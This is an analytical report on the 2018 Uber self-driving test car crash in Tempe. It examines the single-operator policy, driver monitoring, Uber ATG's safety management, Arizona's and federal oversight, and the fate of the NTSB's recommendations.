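When the safety driver joined Uber ATG in June 2017, each test car carried an operator in the driver's seat, who watched the road, and an "event tagger" in the passenger seat, who used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. The safety driver had begun training as a tagger and switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October.

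Uber told the NTSB that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person, and that putting one person in each car instead of two allowed it to run more test cars. Some employees told Wired they had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber says that cost was not a factor. The two explanations are similar, because halving the crew of each car lets the same workforce run twice as many cars.

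Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a company would typically put a driver alone in the car only when testing more mature software. He and his colleagues on the training team were uneasy about the change to solo drivers.

The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. This had little to do with the crash, since she had not touched the tablet in the 19 minutes before it. Two other losses were probably more important.

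The first was a source of feedback about the ADS. According to Wired, under the old routine the person in the driver's seat would ideally call out obstacles and signs, such as a cyclist ahead or a pedestrian on the left, and the tagger would confirm from the laptop that the system had detected each one. The driver had to keep looking at the road to do this, and learned immediately if the ADS had missed something. If a driver had called out "pedestrian" on Mill Avenue, the tagger might have seen that the system had classified her as a vehicle or an unknown object. A driver working alone with the new tablet had no comparable check.

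Once they worked alone, operators also had no colleague in the car to see what they were doing. The NTSB describes the second person as another pair of eyes and a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. The video showed that he had kept typing as the car drove off, which he did not remember. Uber fired him. Both he and Beltran told Wired that they would not have taken their pictures with a colleague beside them. They had an interest in blaming the policy, but few people would probably stream a television show for 40 minutes next to a co-worker whose managers encouraged staff to report violations.

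Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives urging them to put the second operator back, which Uber did nine months later. Fortune (2018) quotes his complaint that in February a car was "damaged nearly every other day". He blamed poor behaviour by operators or the technology, so the email is not evidence that working alone caused the damage.

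### A second operator and gaze alerts

When Uber ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over in an emergency. The other did the tagging and acted as a second monitor of the road and the ADS. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, down from ten, with a compulsory break after two. Fatigue was not a factor in the crash, as the safety driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes, but shorter periods at the wheel should help operators stay alert.

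Uber also fitted a new inward-facing camera that measures the driver's attention. If the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Supervisors had rarely looked at such recordings before the crash. IEEE Spectrum noted in the week of the crash that eye-tracking systems were already inexpensive and widely available.

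The thresholds in the study by Nkusi and colleagues suggest what such a system might have done at Tempe. Their simulated car warned drivers after they looked away for 5 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Under the first rule, the safety driver's last glance would have set off a warning only about a second before impact, too late to stop the car. But she looked down for an average of just over 10 of every 30 seconds, so the second rule would have produced warnings throughout the trip. Her 26.5-second glance would have set off an alert more than 23 minutes before the crash, and under Uber's new arrangement a supervisor would have received a report of it.

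Gaze alerts also have limits. The drivers who hit the barrier in the simulator had these alerts, and Nkusi and colleagues recommend stricter rules for city driving that account for a driver's earlier glances. A person can also face the road without taking in what is there. One of the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) suggests either monitoring drivers' engagement in real time or relying less on them to intervene. Uber ATG did some of both. Besides monitoring drivers, it restored Volvo's AEB and let the ADS brake in an emergency without waiting for the driver.

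## How Uber managed the risk of testing

Uber ATG's managers chose the routes, speeds and crews for its road tests, and decided which faults in the ADS to tolerate. In a control structure, they sit above both the safety driver and the engineers. To control the risks of testing, they needed to know how well the ADS drove and how closely the safety drivers watched it. Uber ATG collected plenty of information about both but used little of it.

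### Who was responsible for safety

Uber set up ATG in 2015, and by March 2018 the unit employed more than 1,000 people. The NTSB found that ATG had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager, and no formal plan assigning responsibilities. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Those two jobs could conflict. The Tempe operations centre existed to run test cars and supply data, so a safety manager who grounded the cars would have halted the same department's work. The NTSB does not say whether this affected any decision, or why Uber ATG had no separate safety staff. Perhaps Uber ATG still worked like a research group, where the people who run an experiment usually also handle its safety.

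Employees had a list of core values instead of a safety plan. IEEE Spectrum quotes some of them, including "We have a bias for action and accountability" and "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter". Engineers do learn from failure, but a failure on a public road may harm other people. Such values also do not help anyone decide whether a particular fault is serious enough to keep a car in the garage.

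### Rules that managers seldom enforced

Uber ATG banned phones for its safety drivers, limited their driving time to 10 hours, and required drug tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion, and after a crash.

Trainers covered the phone ban in a driver's first week, but the written rule was part of a larger policy booklet, and drivers did not sign it separately. The NTSB criticised this as a departure from normal industry practice. This departure probably made little difference at Tempe, because the safety driver knew about the ban, and no one could have told from her signature whether she was obeying it.

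The NTSB describes Uber's drug testing as sporadic, while IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber admitted it had never carried out any drug checks. The safety driver had never taken a test for Uber ATG, and her supervisor, who reached the scene immediately after the crash, did not ask her to take one then. Investigators ruled out impairment, so the lack of testing did not contribute to Elaine Herzberg's death. But it fits a pattern of managers writing rules and then not checking whether anyone followed them.

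Penalties were inconsistent too. The stated penalty for using a phone while driving, a "critical" infraction, was dismissal, but Uber ATG dismissed nine of the 18 drivers it had caught and retrained the other nine. The NTSB does not explain why. Drivers who knew that colleagues had kept their jobs might have thought the ban was less strict than it sounded.

In February 2018, managers sent supervisors a memo saying that tired drivers could go home without being punished. According to the NTSB, this was Uber ATG's only guidance on driver fatigue. Managers relied on drivers to notice and report their own tiredness.

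### What the cameras could have shown

Each test car had a camera facing the driver, so managers could have seen whether drivers were watching the road. Uber ATG told the NTSB that managers checked the videos at random, but that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It kept records only of checks that found a violation.

Uber ATG did not log how many recordings its supervisors checked, so it could not tell how common phone use was. The 18 violations would mean phone use was rare if supervisors had checked 2,000 recordings, but an urgent problem if they had checked only 30.

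Waiting for reports became riskier once drivers worked alone, because the colleague in the next seat had been the person most likely to report a driver. Managers could expect fewer reports and would make fewer checks, and they could easily mistake the lack of reports for good behaviour.

Nobody ever reported the safety driver, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash. In the last quarter of 2017 she received an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. In her managers' process model she was a reliable employee, and they had reasons to believe this, but none came from watching her drive.

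Regular video checks of safety drivers would not have taken much work. Uber ATG had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching five minutes of video per driver each week would have taken about 21 hours, or 80 minutes per supervisor. The safety driver spent a third of the time looking down on the night of the crash, so a five-minute sample from that night would very probably have caught her. The NTSB does not report how she behaved on earlier trips, so regular checks might not have caught her before the crash, but they would still have shown managers how much attention their drivers were paying.

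### What 50,000 runs and 37 incidents could have shown

Uber ATG's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, for a total of about 560,000 miles. That was too few miles to prove the route was safe, though managers may have taken it as proof. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death, so a fleet 50 times as dangerous as ordinary traffic would still have had about a three-in-four chance of completing those runs without killing anyone.

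The details of those runs would have been more informative. Uber ATG used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its drivers for the jaywalkers they routinely met, but did not design its software to account for them. If just one run in a hundred included a jaywalker, the cars had recorded about 500 such runs. Engineers could have checked how often the ADS misclassified the person or kept changing the classification. The NTSB does not describe any such check, and nobody had an obvious reason to look at the data if the pedestrian crossed safely.

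Managers knew that the software was weak. In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. All seven said that engineers knew the ADS had trouble recognising various objects, including pedestrians, or predicting their paths. Team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week. The employees were anonymous and some clearly had grievances, but the NTSB also concluded that Uber ATG should have anticipated these limitations. Uber ATG seems to have lacked a rule about which known faults should prevent testing on public roads, and someone with the authority to apply it.

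Managers could even have wrongly concluded from the crash record that other drivers were the main danger. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle hit the test car. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised it. In another, a safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

In the remaining crash, a test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out from the bicycle lane into the car's lane. According to an internal email seen by Business Insider, the software did not always cope with objects partly blocking its lane. Herzberg, too, was partly in the car's lane shortly before impact. The NTSB does not explain the bollard crash, so its cause may have been different, but a safety manager would have had good reason to investigate it.

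### The chance of two failures at once

A week after the crash, Templeton (2018) wrote in *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* that a crash in testing self-driving cars usually requires the car to make a mistake while the driver is not paying attention, so the risk depends on the product of the two probabilities. A car that needs help more often therefore needs more reliable drivers. Templeton does not think that using one driver is always wrong, but suspects that Uber did it "far, far too soon".

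Reports differ on how often Uber's cars needed human intervention. Templeton cites a New York Times report of one intervention every 13 miles on average, while CityLab (2018) mentions an internal report that some cars in Arizona had trouble going more than a mile. These figures may count different things. The single earlier takeover on the night of the crash suggests that the cars may also have done better on familiar routes.

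Even one intervention every 13 miles is worrying given how often the safety driver looked down. If a driver looks down 34% of the time, she will be looking down for about one in three of the moments when the car needs intervention, or one every 38 miles. This overstates the danger, since most interventions are not emergencies and drivers may look up when traffic gets busy. But Uber ATG could have made this estimate, because it already tracked interventions and its cameras could have shown how often drivers looked down.

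Managers seem to have assumed that a trained driver would be watching, which made it easier to accept unreliable software, restricted braking and the deactivated Volvo systems. They could have checked whether drivers were watching but rarely did.

### A warning five days before the crash

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, the operations manager who asked for the second operator back, emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber ATG, and six other executives and lawyers. He warned that the software was dangerous and that drivers were poorly trained and could keep their jobs despite repeated mistakes. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) published the text of the email.

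According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller wrote that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and that drivers had to take over every one to three miles. He also listed accidents that nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove onto the sidewalk and along it.

The accuracy of his figures is harder to judge. Fortune (2018) reports that The Information verified the claims with current and former employees. But Miller's complaint that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February implies about a dozen cases that month, whereas the NTSB's 37 incidents average about two a month. He may have included minor scrapes or damage under manual control, which the NTSB's count leaves out. Uber ATG's records could also have been incomplete.

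Miller received no direct reply before he left Uber, although someone told him the company would look into the situation, according to road.cc. Five days was not long enough to retrain the drivers, but managers could have grounded the cars, or run fewer of them with two people in each. In his email, Miller had put together information on crashes, training and discipline that a safety manager would normally collect, but Uber ATG had no dedicated safety manager to receive it.

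Business Insider reports that a lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash to complain about long hours and working alone. This email may have been a second warning, or the report may be a confused account of Miller's.

### Pressure for a smoother ride

Some of the evidence for commercial pressure comes from documents, and some from what employees believed about their managers' motives. Business Insider saw documents showing two events in November 2017:

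- A member of the product team asked engineers to consider "rider-experience metrics" and allow at most one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration.
- Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the ADS's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. Within weeks they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

The engineers said it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions" because sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the safety driver did not take over and other motorists were not paying attention. This is consistent with what Uber later told the NTSB.

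Employees told Business Insider that Uber ATG's leaders also wanted to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, on a demonstration ride planned for around April 2018, and feared that he would cancel the project. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. But the documents that Business Insider describes contain no statement that engineers restricted braking for the demonstration. The two-day gap doesn't prove it either, since the engineers may already have been working on the change.

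In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton explains that developers can make a ride smoother just by having the car brake for fewer things. Engineers who considered hard braking dangerous and managers who wanted a comfortable ride therefore both had reason to favor less braking, and little reason to challenge each other. According to the NTSB, Uber ATG stopped carrying passengers that November, so guests at demonstrations would have been the main people to benefit from a smoother ride in the following months.

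Uber's admission is better evidence that its incentives were wrong. In its safety report, the company acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. Like others in the industry, Uber ATG had judged its cars by how far they drove without human help. If managers care too much about that figure, drivers may hesitate to take over when they should. Employees also complained about bonuses for meeting milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

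Some employees blamed poor communication more than ambition. One engineer told Business Insider that teams did not know when another team had disabled a feature, or when a feature had failed a track test. In CAST terms, this is a coordination problem that could make the car unsafe even if every team thought its own decisions were safe.

### What "safety culture" explains

The NTSB listed three failings at Uber ATG that contributed to the crash: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It called them "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The NTSB uses the term "safety culture" to mean the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect how an organisation approaches safety.

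By STAMP's standards, the NTSB's explanation that Uber had a poor safety culture is incomplete. A culture is not a controller with responsibilities and feedback, and nobody can act on a recommendation to improve it without knowing what to change. The explanation is also nearly circular, because the NTSB bases its finding of a poor safety culture partly on the lack of risk assessment and driver oversight, then uses that finding to explain them.

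Culture is part of a CAST analysis, and it helps explain why Uber ATG repeatedly made rules without checking that people followed them. But the analyst also has to identify the specific controls that were missing.

The NTSB does part of this analysis by comparing Uber ATG with the four parts of a safety management system (SMS), an organisation-wide arrangement for managing safety that is well established in aviation. The last column below lists missing controls inferred from the board's findings, not stated in its own wording.

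| Part of an SMS | Finding at Uber ATG | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | No safety plan, and inconsistent use of existing rules | A manager with the authority to stop tests, and criteria for doing so |
| Safety risk management | Too few backups for the ADS's known limitations | A check, before any safeguard is removed, of what will still protect a pedestrian |
| Safety assurance | Little oversight of drivers, despite the cameras | Regular video samples, with the results reported to management |
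| Safety promotion | Poor communication of some policies | A way for staff to report dangers and get an answer |

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, used a more practical definition in an interview published by Aurora (2021), a developer of self-driving vehicles. Borrowing from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he described safety culture as a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". An analyst using this definition would look for decisions where safety conflicted with another goal. One such decision at Uber ATG was the move to a single operator, which allowed the company to run more cars.

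### The new safety department and what became of it

After the crash, Uber ATG reviewed its own safety procedures and commissioned an outside review. According to the NTSB, the outside reviewers recommended a safety management system, senior managers for training and operational safety, and unannounced checks on drivers.

Uber ATG created a separate safety department under someone with long experience in the field. It moved the training and operational safety teams out of operations and made them independent of the teams that developed and tested the ADS. Drivers began signing the phone policy individually, and Uber ATG gave the NTSB records of regular drug tests. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop, which would have given Miller a formal channel for his warning.

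Some employees doubted that enough had changed. They told Business Insider in 2018 that most of the same leaders were still in charge and that the safety team spent most of its time on a list of safety terms. Uber replied that the team was also working on tests. Business Insider later obtained a staff survey in which employees said they felt good about the safety of the cars but were stressed.

In May 2019, Uber ATG told the NTSB that it would need four to five years to fully implement its safety management system (SMS). That November, the board recommended (H-19-52) that ATG complete the SMS and include all four parts. Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora in December 2020, well before the planned completion date.

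The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) still listed the recommendation as open on 1 February 2021. By Sumwalt's interview with Aurora that June, the board had closed it with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which only five other highway safety recommendations had received since 2010. However, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as 26 April 2024. The year may be a typing error, since April 2021 would fit the other two sources.

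Sumwalt credited ATG with setting up a safety management system and promoting the idea across the industry. The rating reflects that effort, but not how well the system would have controlled the risks of ATG's road tests, because Aurora took over ATG before the system was due to be finished.

Aurora has its own SMS, which the certification company TÜV SÜD audited in 2024. The auditor judged Aurora's approach to safety proactive, responsible and thorough, according to a company announcement, *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora’s High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety* (Fleet News Daily, 2024). It is unclear from the announcement how much of the system came from ATG.

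## What public authorities controlled: the road, state permission and federal rules

Uber ATG ran its tests on Tempe's streets, with Arizona's encouragement, in a vehicle subject to federal safety standards. No city, state or federal authority had required the company to explain how it would protect pedestrians.

### The brick path on the median

Elaine Herzberg stepped into the road from a landscaped median about 71 feet wide. Red bricks crossed the median in an X, and the NTSB found that they looked like a pathway. No walkway connected the bricks to the nearest crosswalk, which was 380 feet north at Curry Road. The next nearest crosswalk was 2,700 feet south. This stretch of Mill Avenue had no sidewalks.

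Four signs on the median prohibited crossing. Each had an 18-inch-square symbol and a plaque that read "USE CROSSWALK". Two stood on the median's east edge, about 30 feet north and 130 feet south of the crash site, and faced the northbound road. Someone crossing towards the median could read them, but Herzberg was leaving it and would have seen only their backs. The direction the signs faced probably explains her crossing better than their small size, which Stanton mentioned. However, she may have passed another sign earlier, as the NTSB could not determine how she reached the median.

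If she wanted to reach a point directly across the road, using the crosswalk would have added about 760 feet to her walk, or more than two minutes at the speed the ADS data suggest. A city that builds something like a path to the edge of such a road should expect some people to follow it.

Tempe had little feedback to prompt a change. Its crash records for this stretch listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there on one Tuesday in June 2018, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. The NTSB does not report how many crossed the road, or why the median had a brick pattern. An analyst using CAST would want to know whether anyone at the city had considered how the pattern would look to pedestrians.

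After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. It also added a second sign to each of the four posts, so people on the median can now read the signs. The NTSB made no recommendation to Tempe.

These changes discourage people from crossing at one spot, but a test car still has to avoid hitting people who cross elsewhere. Landsberg noted in his statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen between intersections, away from crosswalks.

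### Arizona's two executive orders

An Arizona executive order covered the tests, although Stanton wrote that no state regulations did. Governor Doug Ducey signed Executive Order 2015-09 in August 2015. It directed state agencies to "undertake any necessary steps to support the testing" of self-driving vehicles, as the law firm Tiffany & Bosco quotes it in *The Road Ahead*. The order required very little. Another law firm, Snell & Wilmer, counted four basic requirements, including accident insurance, a licensed operator authorised by the developer, and some means for that operator to direct the vehicle if it needed help.

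Ducey's office later said the order required an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB understood it to allow an operator outside the vehicle too, and the wording Snell & Wilmer quotes does not say where the operator must be. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel in Tempe, so the difference did not matter there, and under either reading the company did not have to show that she would be watching the road.

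Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after its dispute with California over permits. The Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) said in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that part of the state's appeal was that there were "no special permits or licensing required".

Ducey had also created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, with nine members from his office, three state departments and the University of Arizona. Despite its name, the committee's task was to advise agencies on "how best to advance" testing, according to ADOT's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*. In Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology*, committee member Kevin Biesty of ADOT said the group was looking for ways to advance the technology and remove any regulation that could get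 in the way.

The committee met twice. ABC15's *Governor's Office* (2018) found that the first meeting, in August 2016, lasted 42 minutes and that nobody took minutes at the second meeting, held two months later. ADOT replied that members had kept talking informally. The governor's office said that the committee had fulfilled its purpose by reviewing the executive order and the federal guidelines.

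On 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash, Ducey signed Executive Order 2018-04. It treated cars with and without a person inside differently:

- A company testing with nobody in the car had to send ADOT a written statement within 60 days of starting. The statement had to confirm that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, that it could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if the ADS failed, and that it had the usual registration and insurance. ADOT had no process for checking whether this was true.
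- A company testing with someone in the car had only to obey existing laws and ADOT's ordinary rules. It did not have to submit an application, a safety plan or a statement, and Uber ATG submitted none.

### Why the state knew so little

Arizona met one of Wong and Pawlicki's four conditions for control, the means to act, as it showed when Ducey had ADOT suspend Uber's tests eight days after the crash. It met the other three less fully.

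The state's goal was to attract testing. Even the rules that the 2015 order let ADOT add were those "necessary to support" automated vehicles, in the words of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The NTSB named ADOT's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, but the governor had not instructed ADOT to review any tests. A CAST analysis would therefore examine the governor's office as well.

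Officials also seem to have believed that a person in the driver's seat made a test safe enough. The 2018 order set fewer requirements for tests with someone in the car, and the governor's office defended the state's record after the crash by pointing out that "an operator was behind the wheel". Uber ATG's managers had relied on the same assumption, so the state added no independent protection against an inattentive driver.

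Arizona had almost no feedback that could have corrected this belief. According to Splinter's *Former Uber-Loving Governor Bans Their Self-Driving Car Tests After Fatal Crash*, Uber's internal reports showed that its cars had fallen short of expectations for months, but the company never shared the data with regulators because Arizona did not require it. Police may have told state officials about individual crashes, but they could not have reported how often safety drivers had to take over, or that each car now carried one employee instead of two.

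Two days after Herzberg's death, an ADOT spokesman said that the testing rules would not change (Gastelu, 2018, Fox News). The following week, Ducey suspended Uber, but no other company, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. In October 2018 he established an institute to research automated vehicles and help develop state policy. Still, when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other developers could test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

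### California and Pennsylvania

The rules in California and Pennsylvania are examples of what Arizona could have asked for. California has required permits since 2014, and its Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each application. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber ATG was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. Its transportation department published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force responsible for it told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had strongly influenced it. The table compares the rules for testing with a person in the car, as the NTSB describes them.

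| | Arizona, March 2018 | California | Pennsylvania, from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | None | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Testing before public roads | No requirement | In controlled conditions | In simulation and on a closed course |
| Operators | Ordinary traffic and licensing laws | Specialised training, and active monitoring of the vehicle | A training plan, and measures against fatigue and inattention |
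| Second operator | No requirement | No requirement mentioned | Above 25 mph, unless a lone operator has enhanced training |
| Regular reports on testing | None | Crashes, and a yearly account of disengagements | None mentioned |

Pennsylvania's guidance addresses the Tempe crash most directly. A company that wanted to test at 45 mph with one person in the car would have had to explain how it prevented inattention and describe that person's extra training. The department also required all six companies that applied, including Uber ATG, to clarify their applications or send more documents before they received permits.

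It is less clear that a California permit would have prevented the crash. Uber ATG already trained its operators and told them to monitor the car, and the permit conditions that the NTSB lists do not include checks on whether operators were monitoring it. California's main advantage was the feedback from yearly reports of disengagements, which occur when the operator or the system ends automated driving. These reports would have shown regulators how often Uber's cars needed help.

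The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk (2019), who object that developers can reduce this count by letting the system keep driving when it should hand over control.

In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. The NTSB found no comprehensive study of whether the rules in the other 29 made testing safer, and cautioned that California's and Pennsylvania's might not be the best models.

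### The case for light regulation

Arizona's officials had safety arguments for welcoming the tests. ADOT wrote in an article that automated vehicles could virtually eliminate crashes, which had killed about 35,000 people in the United States and 891 in Arizona in 2015. Computers do not drive drunk, and blind and disabled people who cannot drive would be able to travel by themselves. If the technology fulfils these hopes, each year of delay will mean more deaths.

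Arizona also wanted to attract autonomous-vehicle companies. According to Ducey's announcement of the 2018 order, reproduced in Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey updates autonomous vehicle executive order*, the earlier order brought General Motors, Waymo, Uber and Intel to the state by removing "unnecessary regulations and hurdles". The Goldwater Institute, a free-market advocacy group, praises the limits on ADOT's powers and the minimal reporting requirements for giving companies certainty about the rules.

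Another argument is that Arizona still regulated companies. They had to obey traffic law, and the governor's office promised strong action against any that endangered the public.

The prospect of saving lives is a reason to allow testing, but it is only a weak reason to skip reviewing a company's safety plan first. The review need not take long compared with the years that development takes. California's permit requirement did not keep the industry away, since 62 developers held permits in January 2019. Uber did leave the state rather than apply for one, so rules can affect where a company tests. The promise of strong action is even less convincing as a safeguard, because the state would usually learn of a danger only after someone was hurt.

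### Two regulators and one test car

NHTSA, the federal regulator, sets minimum safety standards for new vehicles and their equipment, and can act when it discovers a defect. The states license drivers and regulate driving on their roads.

Uber's test car complied with state and federal rules. The Volvo met every applicable federal standard when it left the factory, and fitting the ADS did not change that. No standard required AEB, so Uber ATG did not break any by switching off City Safety. The woman in the driver's seat had a valid licence, but the ADS was driving, and neither NHTSA's standards nor Arizona's driving tests covered such systems.

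In CAST terms, this is a gap between controllers. The NTSB observed that in a test vehicle it may not be obvious whether the computer, the human or both are in control, so dividing responsibility between vehicles and drivers does not settle who should oversee the test. A state could reasonably think that judging the software was NHTSA's job, and NHTSA could think that supervising the person behind the wheel was the state's.

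NHTSA had issued guidance instead of standards. In its first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016, it said it planned to ask developers for a safety self-assessment and might later make this compulsory. The 2017 and 2018 versions kept it voluntary. The guidance was especially mild on monitoring the driver's engagement, the issue that mattered most at Tempe. Companies were "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to do so.

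By November 2019, NHTSA had received only 16 self-assessments, although California alone had issued permits to 62 developers. Uber ATG filed its own in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* later reported 23 self-assessments from California's 66 permit holders. The NTSB's Ensar Becic told FreightWaves that some were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures".

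An earlier filing by Uber ATG would probably have changed little by itself. The company could have truthfully described its training course, its ban on phones and its cameras, but NHTSA had no procedure for asking how often anyone watched the recordings.

### Five recommendations and what became of them

The NTSB addressed two recommendations to NHTSA, two to Arizona, and one to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state and municipal officials and writes model programmes for them. The table gives the status of each recommendation in mid-2026.

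| Number | Addressed to | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone who tests an ADS on public roads | Open |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor their operators | Open |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators | No closure listed |
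| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No closure listed |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both of the measures recommended to Arizona | Closed 15 December 2020 |

The first two entries come from NHTSA's list of open recommendations, and the others come from the NTSB's summary of its work on automated vehicles. AAMVA could carry out H-19-51 without any state changing its rules, so its closure does not show that other states now review tests.

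In a letter to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the information in a self-assessment from a safety perspective. The agency considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety, and did not think compulsory reports appropriate "at this time". It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable.

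The reply is partly persuasive about the ADS itself, since the NTSB accepts that a standard measure of how well software detects and classifies objects is hard to devise. But a regulator can ask without such a measure whether a company checks that its safety drivers are watching the road, who can stop a test, and what will brake the car if the driver does not. Those questions concern how a company manages a test, which is why the NTSB had limited its recommendations to testing.

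### Testing with a safety driver in 2026

Arizona's legislature put much of the 2018 executive order into law in 2021. The bill passed the House 59 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. The statute, Arizona State Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, keeps the order's distinction between cars with and without a driver. A company operating cars without a driver must submit a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police, and ADOT can order its cars off the road if it does not. The statute requires neither document when a licensed driver who can take over is on board.

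ADOT does now have an application form for companies that test with a safety driver. On ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, the company affirms three things:

- Its vehicles meet the applicable laws and can comply with traffic rules.
- The person testing or operating the system may receive a citation if the vehicle breaks those rules.
- Only trained people whom the company has authorised will operate or monitor the vehicles.

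ADOT then contacts the company within 24 to 48 hours. The form does not require the plan to manage safety drivers' inattention recommended in H-19-49, or mention the expert review in H-19-50. Uber ATG could probably have signed the form in good faith in March 2018, because its Volvo met federal standards and its safety driver was a trained employee.

Attempts to tighten these rules have so far achieved little. A 2020 bill in the Arizona State Legislature would have required ADOT to write a testing standard and a training curriculum for operators, but it is not among the laws listed in ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Amanda Abruzzo, who manages ADOT's relations with the companies, described better data collection as a goal and reporting requirements as a "possible codification" in a September 2025 presentation, *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment in Arizona*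 (Abruzzo, 2025). Stricter conditions might require new legislation because, according to the Goldwater Institute, ADOT has only the powers over automated vehicles that the law expressly grants it.

The NTSB's central complaint about federal oversight still applies. As of September 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* states that there are no federal requirements for managing safety risk when companies test automated vehicles on public roads. Self-assessments remain voluntary, and NHTSA does not evaluate them.

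NHTSA has considered broader rules. In December 2020 it invited comments on a possible framework for the safety of automated driving systems, and the NTSB responded two months later. By July 2025 NHTSA had proposed several rules on automated vehicle technologies and finalised one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). It otherwise relied on investigations and recalls. Congress had funded grants and studies.

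The main addition since the Tempe crash is feedback from crash reports, which NHTSA collects for automated driving systems under its Standing General Order 2021-01. Abruzzo cites incident data that NHTSA published in August 2025. A similar order in 2018 could have alerted NHTSA to some of Uber ATG's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, but it would not have revealed that a safety driver was watching her phone on a trip that ended without a crash.

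## What other systemic methods found in the same crash

CAST is one of several methods that treat an accident as the product of a whole system. Another is AcciMap, which Stanton and Salmon applied to the Tempe crash alone in *Actor Map and AcciMap*. Read, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) used AcciMap in *Learning lessons for automated vehicle design* to compare automation accidents across several kinds of transport.

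Some researchers used methods other than CAST and AcciMap. Carl Macrae sorted the failures behind the crash into kinds of risk, Sanjeev Appicharla checked Uber and its regulators against a standard chart of safeguards, and Ryan et al. mapped who was responsible for what.

### Macrae's five kinds of risk

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analysed 48 public documents. Eighteen came from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber (including the outside safety review it commissioned) and 23 from the press.

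Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, first labelled everything relevant to the crash in each document. He then merged similar labels into broader concepts, rereading the documents until the concepts accounted for all the main failures. Finally, he compared the result with existing theories of accidents, including Leveson's. An analyst using CAST starts with a control loop and looks for flaws in it, whereas Macrae tried to derive his categories from the evidence, though he read it with those theories in mind.

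He ended up with 24 patterns of failure in five groups.

| Kind of risk | Source of the risk | Example at Uber ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way parts of the system depend on each other | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and rules | Nobody had defined the safety skills that key jobs required |
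| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | Sudden braking and swerving reportedly gave a safety driver mild concussion in late 2017 |
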